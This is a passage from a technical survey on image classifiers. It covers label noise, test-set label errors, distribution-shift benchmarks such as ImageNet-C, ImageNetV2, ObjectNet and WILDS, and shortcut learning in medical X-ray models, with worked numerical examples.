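Web noise did much less damage than random noise. On Stanford Cars, a dataset for telling car models apart, a network trained with 60% web noise had an accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.09 for 60% random noise. The 0.09 does not contradict the calculation above, because that calculation assumes many similar pictures of each class, while Stanford Cars has many classes and few pictures of each.

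The gap probably exists because a wrong search result can still teach the network something. A picture of a similar car helps it learn what cars look like, and a fly labelled "ladybug" contradicts no other label if the dataset has no class for flies. This also matters for networks trained on web pictures with unreliable captions. Real errors are therefore not always worse than random ones, but they are worse when they make a wrong label the most common one for some kind of example.

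Two earlier findings did not carry over. Networks did not clearly learn the correct patterns before the errors, at least on the car pictures, so early stopping may not help. Methods that worked well on random noise also did not necessarily work on web noise. Networks with better results on ImageNet still tended to do better after further training on a new, noisy dataset, so Jiang and Yang recommend starting from a network pretrained on clean data.

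### Three methods for noisy labels

**Loss correction** builds the labellers' habits into training. It uses a transition matrix $T$, in which $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of class $i$ has the label $j$. For the husky example, restricted to two classes, the matrix is

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with huskies in the first row and wolves in the second. During training, the network outputs probabilities $p_i$ for the true classes. The program converts them into probabilities for the recorded labels, $q_j = \sum_i p_i T_{ij}$, and computes the loss from $q$. If the network is certain that a picture shows a husky, then $q$ is 0.4 for "husky" and 0.6 for "wolf", exactly the frequencies in the data. The loss therefore rewards the right answer even though most of the labels are wrong. After training, the developer drops the matrix and uses $p$.

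$T$ is hard to find. Someone has to check a sample of labels, or the program has to estimate the matrix from the noisy data. A single matrix also gives every husky the same chance of being mislabelled, so it cannot describe labellers who mislabel only the huskies in snow.

**Co-teaching** aims to keep wrong labels out of training. Two networks start from different random weights and process the same batches. If a batch has 100 examples and the developer expects 20% of labels to be wrong, each network picks the 80 examples on which its own loss is smallest, and the other network trains on those. The method relies on networks learning patterns before exceptions, so that a large loss suggests a wrong label. Exchanging examples makes each network less likely to reinforce its own mistakes.

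**Confident learning** is a method for finding wrong labels so that people can correct or remove them. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) describes its steps. The usual version first splits the data into several parts and gets predictions for each part from a network trained on the others, so that no network is used to check labels it has memorised. It then computes a threshold for each class, the average predicted probability of that class among the examples labelled with it. If pictures labelled "husky" get an average husky probability of 0.7, a picture labelled "wolf" with a husky probability of 0.75 counts as a likely husky.

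Next, the program counts these disagreements. Suppose 1,000 pictures are labeled "wolf", and 800 of them pass the threshold for some class, 720 as wolves and 80 as huskies. The program estimates that 10% of the wolf labels are wrong. One variant then flags the 100 of the 1,000 pictures with the lowest wolf probability.

### Wrong labels in test sets

Confident learning can also find label errors in test sets. *Fault Lines* (Jackson, Groth and Harmouch, 2025) cites work by Northcutt and colleagues on widely used benchmarks, including ImageNet and CIFAR-10, where estimated error rates reach 10%. Such errors distort measured accuracy and can make a worse model rank above a better one.

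This can happen when one model has learned the labellers' mistakes. Training and test labels usually come from the same procedure, so a flexible model can gain marks by reproducing its habits. Here is an invented example with 1,000 test pictures, of which 60 have wrong labels:

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 940 correctly labelled pictures | 890 | 895 |
| Gives the true class on the 60 mislabelled pictures | 50 | 25 |
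| Gives the recorded wrong label on those 60 | 5 | 30 |
| Score with the original labels | 895 | 925 |
| Score after correction | 940 | 920 |

The larger model leads by 30 pictures before the correction and trails by 20 after it. Removing the 60 pictures instead would leave it five ahead, so deleting doubtful examples can favor a different model than correcting them does.

The number of errors a cleaning pass finds depends heavily on the kind of noise. Pickler and colleagues let each detection method flag as many examples as there were wrong labels and measured the share of errors it missed. The table compares the small-loss test behind co-teaching, the variant of confident learning described above, and the researchers' own method, which averages the network's predictions over all training epochs and measures how far the recorded label scores below the highest-scoring alternative.

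| Dataset | Source of errors | Wrong labels | Small loss missed | Confident learning missed | Averaged predictions missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | random | 20% | 9.0% | 9.3% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | each class confused with one other | 20% | 13.3% | 33.1% | 6.1% |
| CIFAR-10N | human labels, combined | 9% | 33.9% | 37.4% | 23.4% |
| CIFAR-10N | human labels, worst case | 40% | 15.8% | 16.5% | 12.6% |
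| Clothing1M | real | 38% | 32.3% | 38.4% | 28.4% |
| Food-101N | real | 19% | 43.8% | 44.7% | 35.1% |

The task is harder at lower noise levels, since flagging examples at random would miss 91% of the errors at 9% noise but only 60% at 40%. Food-101N and CIFAR-100 make a fairer comparison, with about 100 classes each. The averaged predictions missed 9.5% of the errors when 20% of CIFAR-100's labels were randomly wrong, and 35.1% on Food-101N, where the error rate is slightly lower. The datasets differ in other ways too, but real errors are probably much harder to find, because many of them look plausible.

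### Dedicated methods against ordinary training

Ma and colleagues compared ordinary training with ten methods designed for noisy labels. Three of their datasets had real label errors. In DRTiD, community health workers had graded photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease, and experts supplied the correct grades. Kaggle DR+ also has graded retinal photographs. In CheXpert, a program had extracted the labels for chest X-rays from written reports. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training and five of the methods. The first number in each cell is the average over the last five epochs, and the second is from the epoch with the best score on a noisy validation set.

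| Training method | Tissue slides, 50% synthetic noise | DRTiD | Kaggle DR+ | CheXpert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 56.5 / 76.3 | 46.4 / 59.4 | 65.6 / 67.2 | 37.1 / 34.3 |
| VolMinNet | 54.0 / 72.2 | 47.5 / 47.7 | 54.2 / 57.4 | 28.6 / 39.4 |
| Co-teaching | 86.5 / 89.6 | 38.3 / 36.9 | 62.4 / 62.8 | 35.3 / 35.8 |
| DivideMix | 82.4 / 88.4 | 41.1 / 52.7 | 54.0 / 67.4 | 21.2 / 33.6 |
| SCE | 56.2 / 90.4 | 56.0 / 55.1 | 65.9 / 65.5 | 40.5 / 38.2 |
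| CDR | 59.1 / 81.7 | 50.8 / 52.6 | 67.9 / 67.5 | 38.0 / 35.8 |

VolMinNet estimates a transition matrix during training. DivideMix resembles co-teaching but keeps the pictures with suspect labels and ignores those labels. SCE changes the loss to limit the influence of wrong labels, and CDR limits how much training updates the parameters that seem to be fitting noise.

Co-teaching and DivideMix performed very well on synthetic noise that imitated plausible mistakes, but on real noise they mostly did worse than ordinary training. SCE and CDR beat ordinary training on all three real datasets, but early stopping removes much of their advantage. On DRTiD, ordinary training with early stopping reached 59.4%, and none of the ten methods matched it under the same stopping rule. CheXpert is the exception, because early stopping lowered ordinary training's accuracy there and six of the ten methods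 then did better. Dedicated methods therefore do not reliably beat ordinary training under real noise, at least on these medical images.

Rare classes explain part of the failure. A network has a large loss on classes it has rarely seen, so co-teaching treats their correct labels as errors. On a set of skin pictures with 20% synthetic noise, it discarded every correctly labelled example of two rare classes early in training and never classified a picture of either class correctly. On DRTiD, it failed completely on the two most severe of the five grades. Ma and colleagues modified a method called DISC to use a separate threshold for each class and a loss term from SCE. With early stopping, the modified method beat ordinary training by 1.7 points on Kaggle DR+ and 6.9 on CheXpert, but did 1.1 points worse on DRTiD.

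Co-teaching can also fail when the wrong labels form a pattern. Islam, Kristiadi and Milani (2026), in *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions*, damaged CIFAR-10 pictures, had four networks label them and took each label from one of the four at random. They then trained new networks on the undamaged pictures with these labels. When simulated snow had made 19% of the labels wrong, co-teaching reached 84.3% accuracy and ordinary training 78.9%. When heavy static had made 49% wrong, co-teaching reached only 44.9% and ordinary training 60.6%. The amount of noise was not the only cause, because co-teaching did better, with 65.8% against 63.3%, on an older benchmark where imperfect networks had mislabelled 48% of undamaged pictures.

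The labelling networks had often mistaken pictures full of static for frogs. The share of "frog" labels rose by 22 percentage points, and only 24% of the pictures with that label showed frogs. A new network could learn this error as easily as a real pattern, so a small loss no longer indicated a correct label. DivideMix also did badly, but it trailed ordinary training even at 10% noise, so its low scores may have another cause. People labelling the same pictures might make different mistakes.

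### Wrong labels in tables

The contrast between random and systematic errors also appears in tabular data. Jackson and colleagues tested 22 models on 15 tables, with outcomes such as loan repayment and hospital readmission. They added all the errors themselves, in patterns based on known biases in data collection.

Random errors had little effect on accuracy. With 30% to 40% of labels flipped, the average accuracy of CatBoost, a version of gradient-boosted trees, fell from 85.1% to 83.6%. Its AUC fell further, from 0.840 to 0.788, so it became noticeably worse at ranking cases even though most of its yes-or-no answers were still right.

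For the biased errors, the researchers changed 30% of the labels in one subgroup, mostly in one direction. In a table about high blood pressure, for example, they changed labels only for poor people who had the condition, recording them as not having it. This made about 7% of a table's labels wrong on average. The AUC of one neural network, a ResNet, fell by 4.4%, roughly as much as when 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong at random.

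Biased errors can also harm one group while leaving the overall score almost unchanged. On a table of unemployment data, accuracy stayed near 97%, but the gap between racial groups in the share of positive cases identified reached 0.79 for logistic regression, a simple linear model. Jackson and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of labels from each sensitive subgroup and monitoring the model's performance on each one.

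## From 2018: new test sets, corrupted images and distribution shift

Even a correctly labelled test set measures only how well a network does on pictures like the ones in it. From 2018, researchers tested image networks on pictures that differed from the training data in known ways. Some damaged the original test pictures with software, and others collected new photographs.

### ImageNet-C: damaged pictures

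Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by damaging ImageNet's validation images, which most researchers use as a test set, in 15 ways. These are three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four effects of weather and light (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four digital changes, such as pixelation. Each has five levels of severity, giving 75 damaged versions of every image. The benchmark's rules discourage training on the same kinds of damage, because earlier studies had found that training on one kind of blur did not prepare a network for others.

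Let $E_{s,c}$ be a network's error rate on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error compares it with AlexNet's, and the mean corruption error averages the result over all 15 corruptions:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}, \qquad \mathrm{mCE} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c}\mathrm{CE}_c.$$

Suppose a network's error rates in fog are 30%, 35%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and AlexNet's are 55%, 65%, 75%, 85% and 90%. The sums are 215 and 370, so the corruption error for fog is 58%. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average.

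ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network with 50 layers, had an error rate of 23.9% on clean pictures, which was 55% of AlexNet's 43.5%. Its mean corruption error was 76.7% of AlexNet's, so progress since AlexNet had been much smaller on damaged pictures. Hendrycks and Dietterich also subtracted each network's clean error before dividing by AlexNet's result, to measure only the error added by the damage. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet, and they concluded that robustness itself had barely changed. However, the measure somewhat disadvantages accurate networks, because their error has more room to rise. AlexNet's can rise by at most 56.5 points from its clean rate, and ResNet-50's by 76.1.

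Some later designs did better on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, had a mean corruption error of 62.2%, and its score after subtracting clean errors was 80.1%. Adding restyled copies of the training images, which make texture a less reliable cue, lowered ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 69.3%.

ImageNet-C covers only some of the problems found in real images. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes ?* (2019) criticises it for leaving out rotated and shifted images and objects partly hidden behind others.

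### ImageNetV2: repeating the collection

By 2019 researchers had been comparing models on the same ImageNet pictures for almost a decade, and many suspected that the models had become tuned to those pictures. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this by repeating the original collection procedure to build a new test set, ImageNetV2, with ten pictures for each of the 1,000 classes. They took photographs from Flickr, one of ImageNet's sources, uploaded at around the same time as ImageNet's. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw grids of 48 candidates and selected those that showed a given class. The grids also contained some original ImageNet pictures, so the researchers could match new pictures to old ones by selection frequency, the share of workers who selected a picture.

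Every network did worse on it, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking hardly changed. ResNet-152 was 21st on both test sets and AlexNet was 64th on both. A straight line fitted the results well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2.$$

For each extra point that models gained on the old test set, they gained 1.11 points on the new one. In a similar repetition of CIFAR-10, they gained 1.69. If later models had improved by tuning to the old test set, their gains should have been smaller on new pictures. Repeated use of the test sets is therefore an unlikely cause of the drops, although the experiment can't rule out that it caused an equal drop for every model.

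Recht and colleagues suspected that small differences in how people selected the pictures were responsible. To see how much selection matters, they drew three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand.

| Rule for choosing pictures | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Match ImageNet's frequencies (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
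| At least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets are correctly labelled, yet accuracy differs by about 14 points between the first and the last.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020) shows that the matching was biased because a few workers can give only a rough estimate of a picture's selection frequency. Suppose ten workers judge each picture, and every picture is either clear, with a true frequency of 0.8, or doubtful, with a true frequency of 0.5. Suppose also that half of the new candidates are clear, compared with 90% of ImageNet's pictures, because ImageNet's makers had already removed most of the doubtful ones. Among pictures that exactly seven of the ten workers selected, about 63% of the new ones are clear, compared with 94% of the old ones. The true frequency therefore averages 0.69 for the new pictures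 and 0.78 for the old ones, although the measured frequency is 0.7 for both.

The new test set therefore contains more doubtful pictures than the matching suggests. Between the first two rows of the table, accuracy rose by 8.6 points as the average frequency rose by 0.12, so a hidden mismatch of a few hundredths could explain several points of the drop. This weakens ImageNetV2 as evidence that networks fail on new pictures of the same kind. It does not affect the finding about the ranking, and the extra difficulty need not be the same for people and networks. Recht and colleagues tested people on CIFAR-10 and found them about as accurate on the new pictures that were hardest for networks as on the original ones.

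### ObjectNet: unusual rooms and angles

People rarely post photographs on the web of objects in unusual places or positions, such as a chair lying on its side in a bathroom. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid workers to take such pictures. An app told them to take a household object to one of four rooms, turn it to match a box drawn on the phone's screen and photograph it from one of three viewpoints. The app chose the room, rotation and viewpoint at random. The team discarded about half of the pictures, some because workers had photographed a screen instead of an object, and kept 50,000 in 313 classes.

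ObjectNet and ImageNet share 113 object classes. Six leading networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet's images of these classes than on ImageNet's. ResNet-152 named 29% of the ObjectNet objects correctly with one guess. In a preliminary test, seven people asked which objects were present answered correctly about 95% of the time.

Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to the conditions they controlled. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by 15 points between the best and worst rooms, 20 between rotations and 15 between viewpoints. These gaps are probably overstated, because the researchers sorted the rooms from best to worst separately for each class and then averaged. With only about 40 pictures per class in each room, this sorting would produce a gap of roughly ten points even if the room made no difference.

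Another possible cause of the drop is the scene around the object. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) argues that ImageNet networks learned from pictures of individual objects, whereas ObjectNet's pictures also show the surroundings. This may explain part of the drop, but probably not most of it, because ObjectNet's objects are usually in the centre, rarely hidden and often in uncluttered places. Networks may also have relied on shortcuts, such as an object's usual background.

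Retraining ResNet-152's last layer on eight ObjectNet pictures per class raised its accuracy from 29% to only 39%, and 64 per class raised it to only 50%. On eleven other datasets, eight pictures per class had typically added about 37 percentage points.

### Accuracy on the line

Although accuracy fell on all these test sets, networks that did better on the original test usually did better on the new one too. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) examined this pattern with more than 3,000 models. They plotted each model's accuracy on the original test against its accuracy on shifted data and used $R^2$ to measure how closely the points followed a straight line. An $R^2$ of 1 means every point lies on the line.

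| Training data | Shifted test data | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | new pictures from the same source | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite pictures | later years, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | new cameras, pretrained networks | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs | new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 0.536 |
| CIFAR-10 | random noise on each pixel | 0.44 |

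Where the values were high, the choice of method hardly mattered. On CIFAR-10, simple methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as deep networks. Training for longer, or on more data from the same source, moved a model along the line but not above it.

The lines are straightest on a probit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, an accuracy $\alpha$ becomes $\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2.

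Recht and colleagues had already offered a simple model that produces such lines. Every picture has a difficulty, every network has a skill $s$, and the network is right with probability $\Phi(s - \text{difficulty})$. If difficulties in a test set follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the network's accuracy is

$$\alpha = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\alpha) = \frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}.$$

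A second test set has its own $\mu$ and $\sigma$, but each network's skill $s$ stays the same. Both probit accuracies are then linear functions of $s$, and so of each other. Harder pictures lower every network's score without changing the ranking. The model assumes that one number describes a network's skill on both test sets. If two networks are equally good on clean pictures but differ in how well they cope with noise, they cannot both lie on the line.

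### Effective robustness

If accuracy on the original test already predicts accuracy on shifted data, a method that raises both may have done nothing specific about the shift. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is network $f$'s accuracy on the original test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its accuracy on shifted data. The baseline $\beta$ is a line, fitted to ordinary networks, that predicts $\mathrm{acc}_2$ from $\mathrm{acc}_1$. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs on a stretched scale, but the straight line for ImageNetV2 is accurate enough for an example. The accuracies below are invented.

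| Network | Original test | Shifted test | Baseline prediction | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.0 | 64.2 | 64.2 | 0.0 |
| Larger ordinary | 80.0 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary with method A | 74.0 | 65.0 | 61.9 | +3.1 |
| Ordinary with method B | 70.0 | 60.0 | 57.5 | +2.5 |

The larger network is the most accurate on shifted data, but its accuracy there is just what its original score predicts. Methods A and B both have positive effective robustness, even though method B lowers the network's accuracy on both tests. To detect this, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that a method causes. It is +0.8 points for method A and −4.2 for method B.

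Adversarial training, which adds tiny, deliberately misleading changes to the training pictures, behaved somewhat like method B. On a test with neighbouring video frames, networks trained this way had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. But for the ResNet-50 versions, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points, so ordinary training would have given better results on the shifted data.

### Artificial damage and natural change

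Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet networks, 86 of which used some method meant to increase robustness. Several methods worked well on artificially damaged pictures, but this did little to predict robustness to natural shifts, where the photographs are unmodified and only their source differs. Excluding standard networks, the correlation between effective robustness on damaged pictures and on ImageNetV2 was 0.24 (1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none). For pictures altered deliberately to mislead a network, the correlation was −0.05. No single kind of damage consistently predicted robustness to natural shifts.

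The result concerns averages over many kinds of damage, and there were exceptions. On a test set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet's classes, combining two methods of distorting the training pictures gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points. ImageNet-C is still useful for someone who expects fog or blur, but it cannot replace a test on photographs from the place where the network will be used.

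Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points. But one network trained on 300 million pictures had an effective robustness of −0.23 points. Shrinking ImageNet's training set by a factor of up to 32 lowered accuracy but left effective robustness unchanged, so the number of pictures alone does not explain the gains. Larger gains came in 2021 with CLIP, a network trained on web pictures and their captions.

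A test set of difficult pictures may not remain a good test of robustness for long. The benchmark ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. Networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, but above that level each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet comes with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A.

### WILDS: hospitals, cameras and customers

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) covers distribution shift beyond ImageNet, with ten datasets from applications where it is a known problem. Most are split by group or time, so the test data come from cameras, hospitals, customers or years absent from the training data. For others, the benchmark measures performance on the group for which the model does worst.

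One such test, Camelyon17, consists of about 450,000 small pictures cut from 50 microscope slides of lymph nodes, ten slides from each of five Dutch hospitals. The task is to decide whether the centre of each picture contains tumour tissue. Half of them do, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. Hospitals stain and scan their slides differently, which changes the colours but not the diagnosis.

Koh and colleagues trained networks on slides from three hospitals. They used slides from a fourth hospital to choose settings and decide when to stop training, and kept slides from a fifth, which looked the most different, for the final test. Accuracy averaged 93.2% on other pictures from the training hospitals, 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

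To test whether the fifth hospital's slides were simply harder to read, the team moved one of the ten into the training set. Accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%, so much of the drop occurred because the model had not been trained on slides from that hospital.

Results at the fifth hospital also varied by chance, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten training runs that differed only in their random seeds. Some of these networks did well at every hospital, but developers could not reliably pick them out using results from the other four. A developer who tests a network at one new hospital can therefore misjudge how it will do at the next.

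Koh and colleagues deliberately chose datasets with large performance drops for WILDS, so its gaps are not a representative sample. They also found real shifts that caused no appreciable drop, including some between locations in driving images and between users in online reviews.

### Training methods designed for shift

Koh and colleagues compared ordinary training, which minimises the average loss, with three methods that use information about each example's source, such as the hospital it came from. CORAL encourages a network's features to have similar averages and correlations in every source. IRM tries to learn features for which the same final classifier is best in every source. Group DRO minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

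The table covers eight of the datasets. Each has its own performance measure, scored out of 100, and higher is better. The first column of scores is for ordinary training without the shift, and the others are for shifted data.

| Dataset | Shift | No shift | Ordinary | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife photographs | new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
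| Tumour slides | new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| Cell pictures | new laboratory batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Molecules | new structures | 34.4 | 27.2 | 17.9 | 15.6 | 22.4 |
| Satellite pictures | later years, worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| Online comments | worst demographic group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |
| Product reviews | new users, 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 | 52.9 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
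| Program code | new projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |

Ordinary training beat all three methods on six of the eight datasets. CORAL had a small lead on wildlife photographs. The clear exception was a dataset of online comments, where the network has to detect abuse and is scored on the demographic group for which it does worst. Every group appears in the training data for this task, so a method can improve the score by giving a small group more weight. CORAL and IRM gained on this dataset because the researchers sampled the small group more often. Reweighting existing examples helps much less when the training data has none from the test hospital.

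Knowing the specific shift can help more than a general method. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work on slides from the same source, in which varying the stain colours during training closed the gap between hospitals. This approach requires knowing in advance that the stain is what changes.

### Where the line weakens or reverses

The tumour slides are also an exception to accuracy on the line. Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at the fifth hospital. Pretraining on ImageNet did not strengthen the relationship between the two accuracies. Heavily distorting the training images reduced the variation but did not remove it. A likely reason is that the training data do not determine how a network should treat an unfamiliar stain, so networks that agree on familiar slides can differ on new ones.

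Random noise on CIFAR-10 is another exception, and Miller and colleagues tested an explanation for it. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are similar, but the noise changes each pixel independently. When the researchers used noise with the same correlations between pixels as the photographs, $R^2$ rose from 0.44 to 0.93. How well the line fits therefore depends partly on the kind of change, not just on its strength.

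Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that when noisy data is combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the task, accuracy on shifted data can fall as accuracy on the original test rises. They also proved a lower bound on the error of linear classifiers under these conditions.

For example, suppose a network computes the score $2c + wz$ and answers "husky" if it is positive and "wolf" if it is negative. The useful feature $c$ is 1 for huskies and −1 for wolves, and $z$ is an irrelevant property of the background. In the original data $z$ stays between −0.1 and 0.1, so a weight of $w = 1$ never changes an answer. If $z$ is −3 in every picture from a new camera, a husky's score becomes −1 and the network calls it a wolf. A network that memorises wrong labels can end up with such weights, because it has to use irrelevant details to tell the mislabelled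 pictures from the rest. If the networks that memorise the most also do slightly better on the original test, the line slopes downwards.

The two findings are compatible. Miller and colleagues showed that the linear relationship between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy holds for many shifts, most clearly on carefully labelled benchmarks. Sanyal and colleagues showed that it can fail when data contain wrong labels and irrelevant features. Both are common in real-world data, so a higher benchmark score is a less reliable guide to performance on such data.

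In *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, Khaitan and Banerjee (2026) introduced a way to measure the effects of shift, based on how differently a network's internal connections respond to different classes. For three ImageNet networks, including a vision transformer, the average difference between classes was 66% to 83% smaller on artistic renditions than on ordinary photographs. This suggests that the shift affects a network's internal features as well as its final answers, but the study did not establish how well the measure predicts accuracy.

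In *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) used controlled splits to test networks that predict how vehicles will move, a task in self-driving. In one test they held out the 15% of scenes with the most irrelevant road users and then deleted those road users, which ideally should not affect the predictions. For four transformer networks, the error in the predicted final position was 21% to 27% higher than on familiar scenes, while with a random split it changed by about 1% at most. The four networks ranked in the same order by this error, as accuracy on the line would predict, though four are too few to establish a trend.

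Part of the increase probably has another cause. The error of a simple predictor that ignores the map and all other road users also rose, by 12%. Deleting road users cannot affect that predictor, so the vehicles in the held-out scenes must have been harder to predict.

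## From 2018: clinical models outside the data they were built on

Hospital data has several of the problems described so far. Scanners and patients differ between sites, labels often come from written reports, and many values are missing. When accuracy drops at a new hospital, as it did on the tumour slides in WILDS, one possible reason is that the model never learned to recognise the disease.

### Learning the hospital instead of the disease

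Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, use an artificial task to show how a network can come to rely on a shortcut instead of the intended cue. They trained a small dense network to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned position instead of shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, since the moons were smaller, and nothing in the training data showed which rule the researchers wanted.

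The best-known medical case is a study of chest X-rays by Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained convolutional networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems and kept a third system for external validation, which means testing on data from a site not used to build the model.

| Source | X-rays | With pneumonia | Share |
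|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 1,353 | 1.2% |
| Mount Sinai | 42,396 | 14,515 | 34.2% |
| Indiana University | 3,807 | 39 | 1.0% |

Mount Sinai's pneumonia rate was high partly because most of its X-rays were of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department. Its labeling was also more liberal, and an X-ray counted as pneumonia if a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

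These rates make the hospital's name a strong predictor. Suppose a program ignores the lungs and ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Mount Sinai supplied 91.5% of the pneumonia cases in the two collections, and NIH supplied 79.9% of the X-rays without pneumonia. The program ranks a pair correctly if the case is from Mount Sinai and the other X-ray is from NIH. If both come from the same hospital, they tie and count half. The AUC is therefore

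$$0.915 \times 0.799 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(0.915 \times 0.201 + 0.085 \times 0.799) = 0.857.$$

Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test set. Their network, trained on both hospitals, scored 0.931 on the combined test set, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones. The single-hospital scores are more relevant to a doctor, who has to distinguish between patients in the same hospital. On the Indiana X-rays, the network scored 0.815.

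A second network, trained to identify which hospital an X-ray came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

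To test whether different pneumonia rates make the shortcut more likely, the team drew groups of 10,000 patients from each hospital and varied only the rates. The second column below is calculated from the rates as above.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from the hospital alone | Network's AUC, both hospitals | Network's AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
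| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the internal and external scores agreed. The larger the difference between the rates, the more the internal score overstated performance elsewhere. It is less certain that the shortcut made the networks worse at detecting pneumonia in Indiana, because Indiana had only 39 cases and the confidence intervals for its scores overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals scored higher in Indiana than the networks trained on only one, which scored 0.725 and 0.756.

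Using data from a single hospital does not remove such shortcuts. Mount Sinai's wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network classified portable X-rays by department without error. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### COVID-19 X-rays

In 2020, researchers trying to detect COVID-19 built datasets with an extreme form of this problem. They took all the positive X-rays from one collection and all the negative ones from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this design with 408 positive X-rays, gathered from published figures and websites, and the 112,120 NIH X-rays as negatives. The network did very well on held-out X-rays from the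 same collections but lost half its predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

Training on the Valencia data and testing on the first dataset also produced a large drop, even though Valencia's positives and negatives came from the same region. Simpler models did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencia X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it, so different definitions of "positive" were not the main cause.

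They then edited individual X-rays. In one pair, they swapped the left/right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The network's estimated odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative X-ray and fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive one. Swapping random patches of the same size nearly always had a smaller effect.

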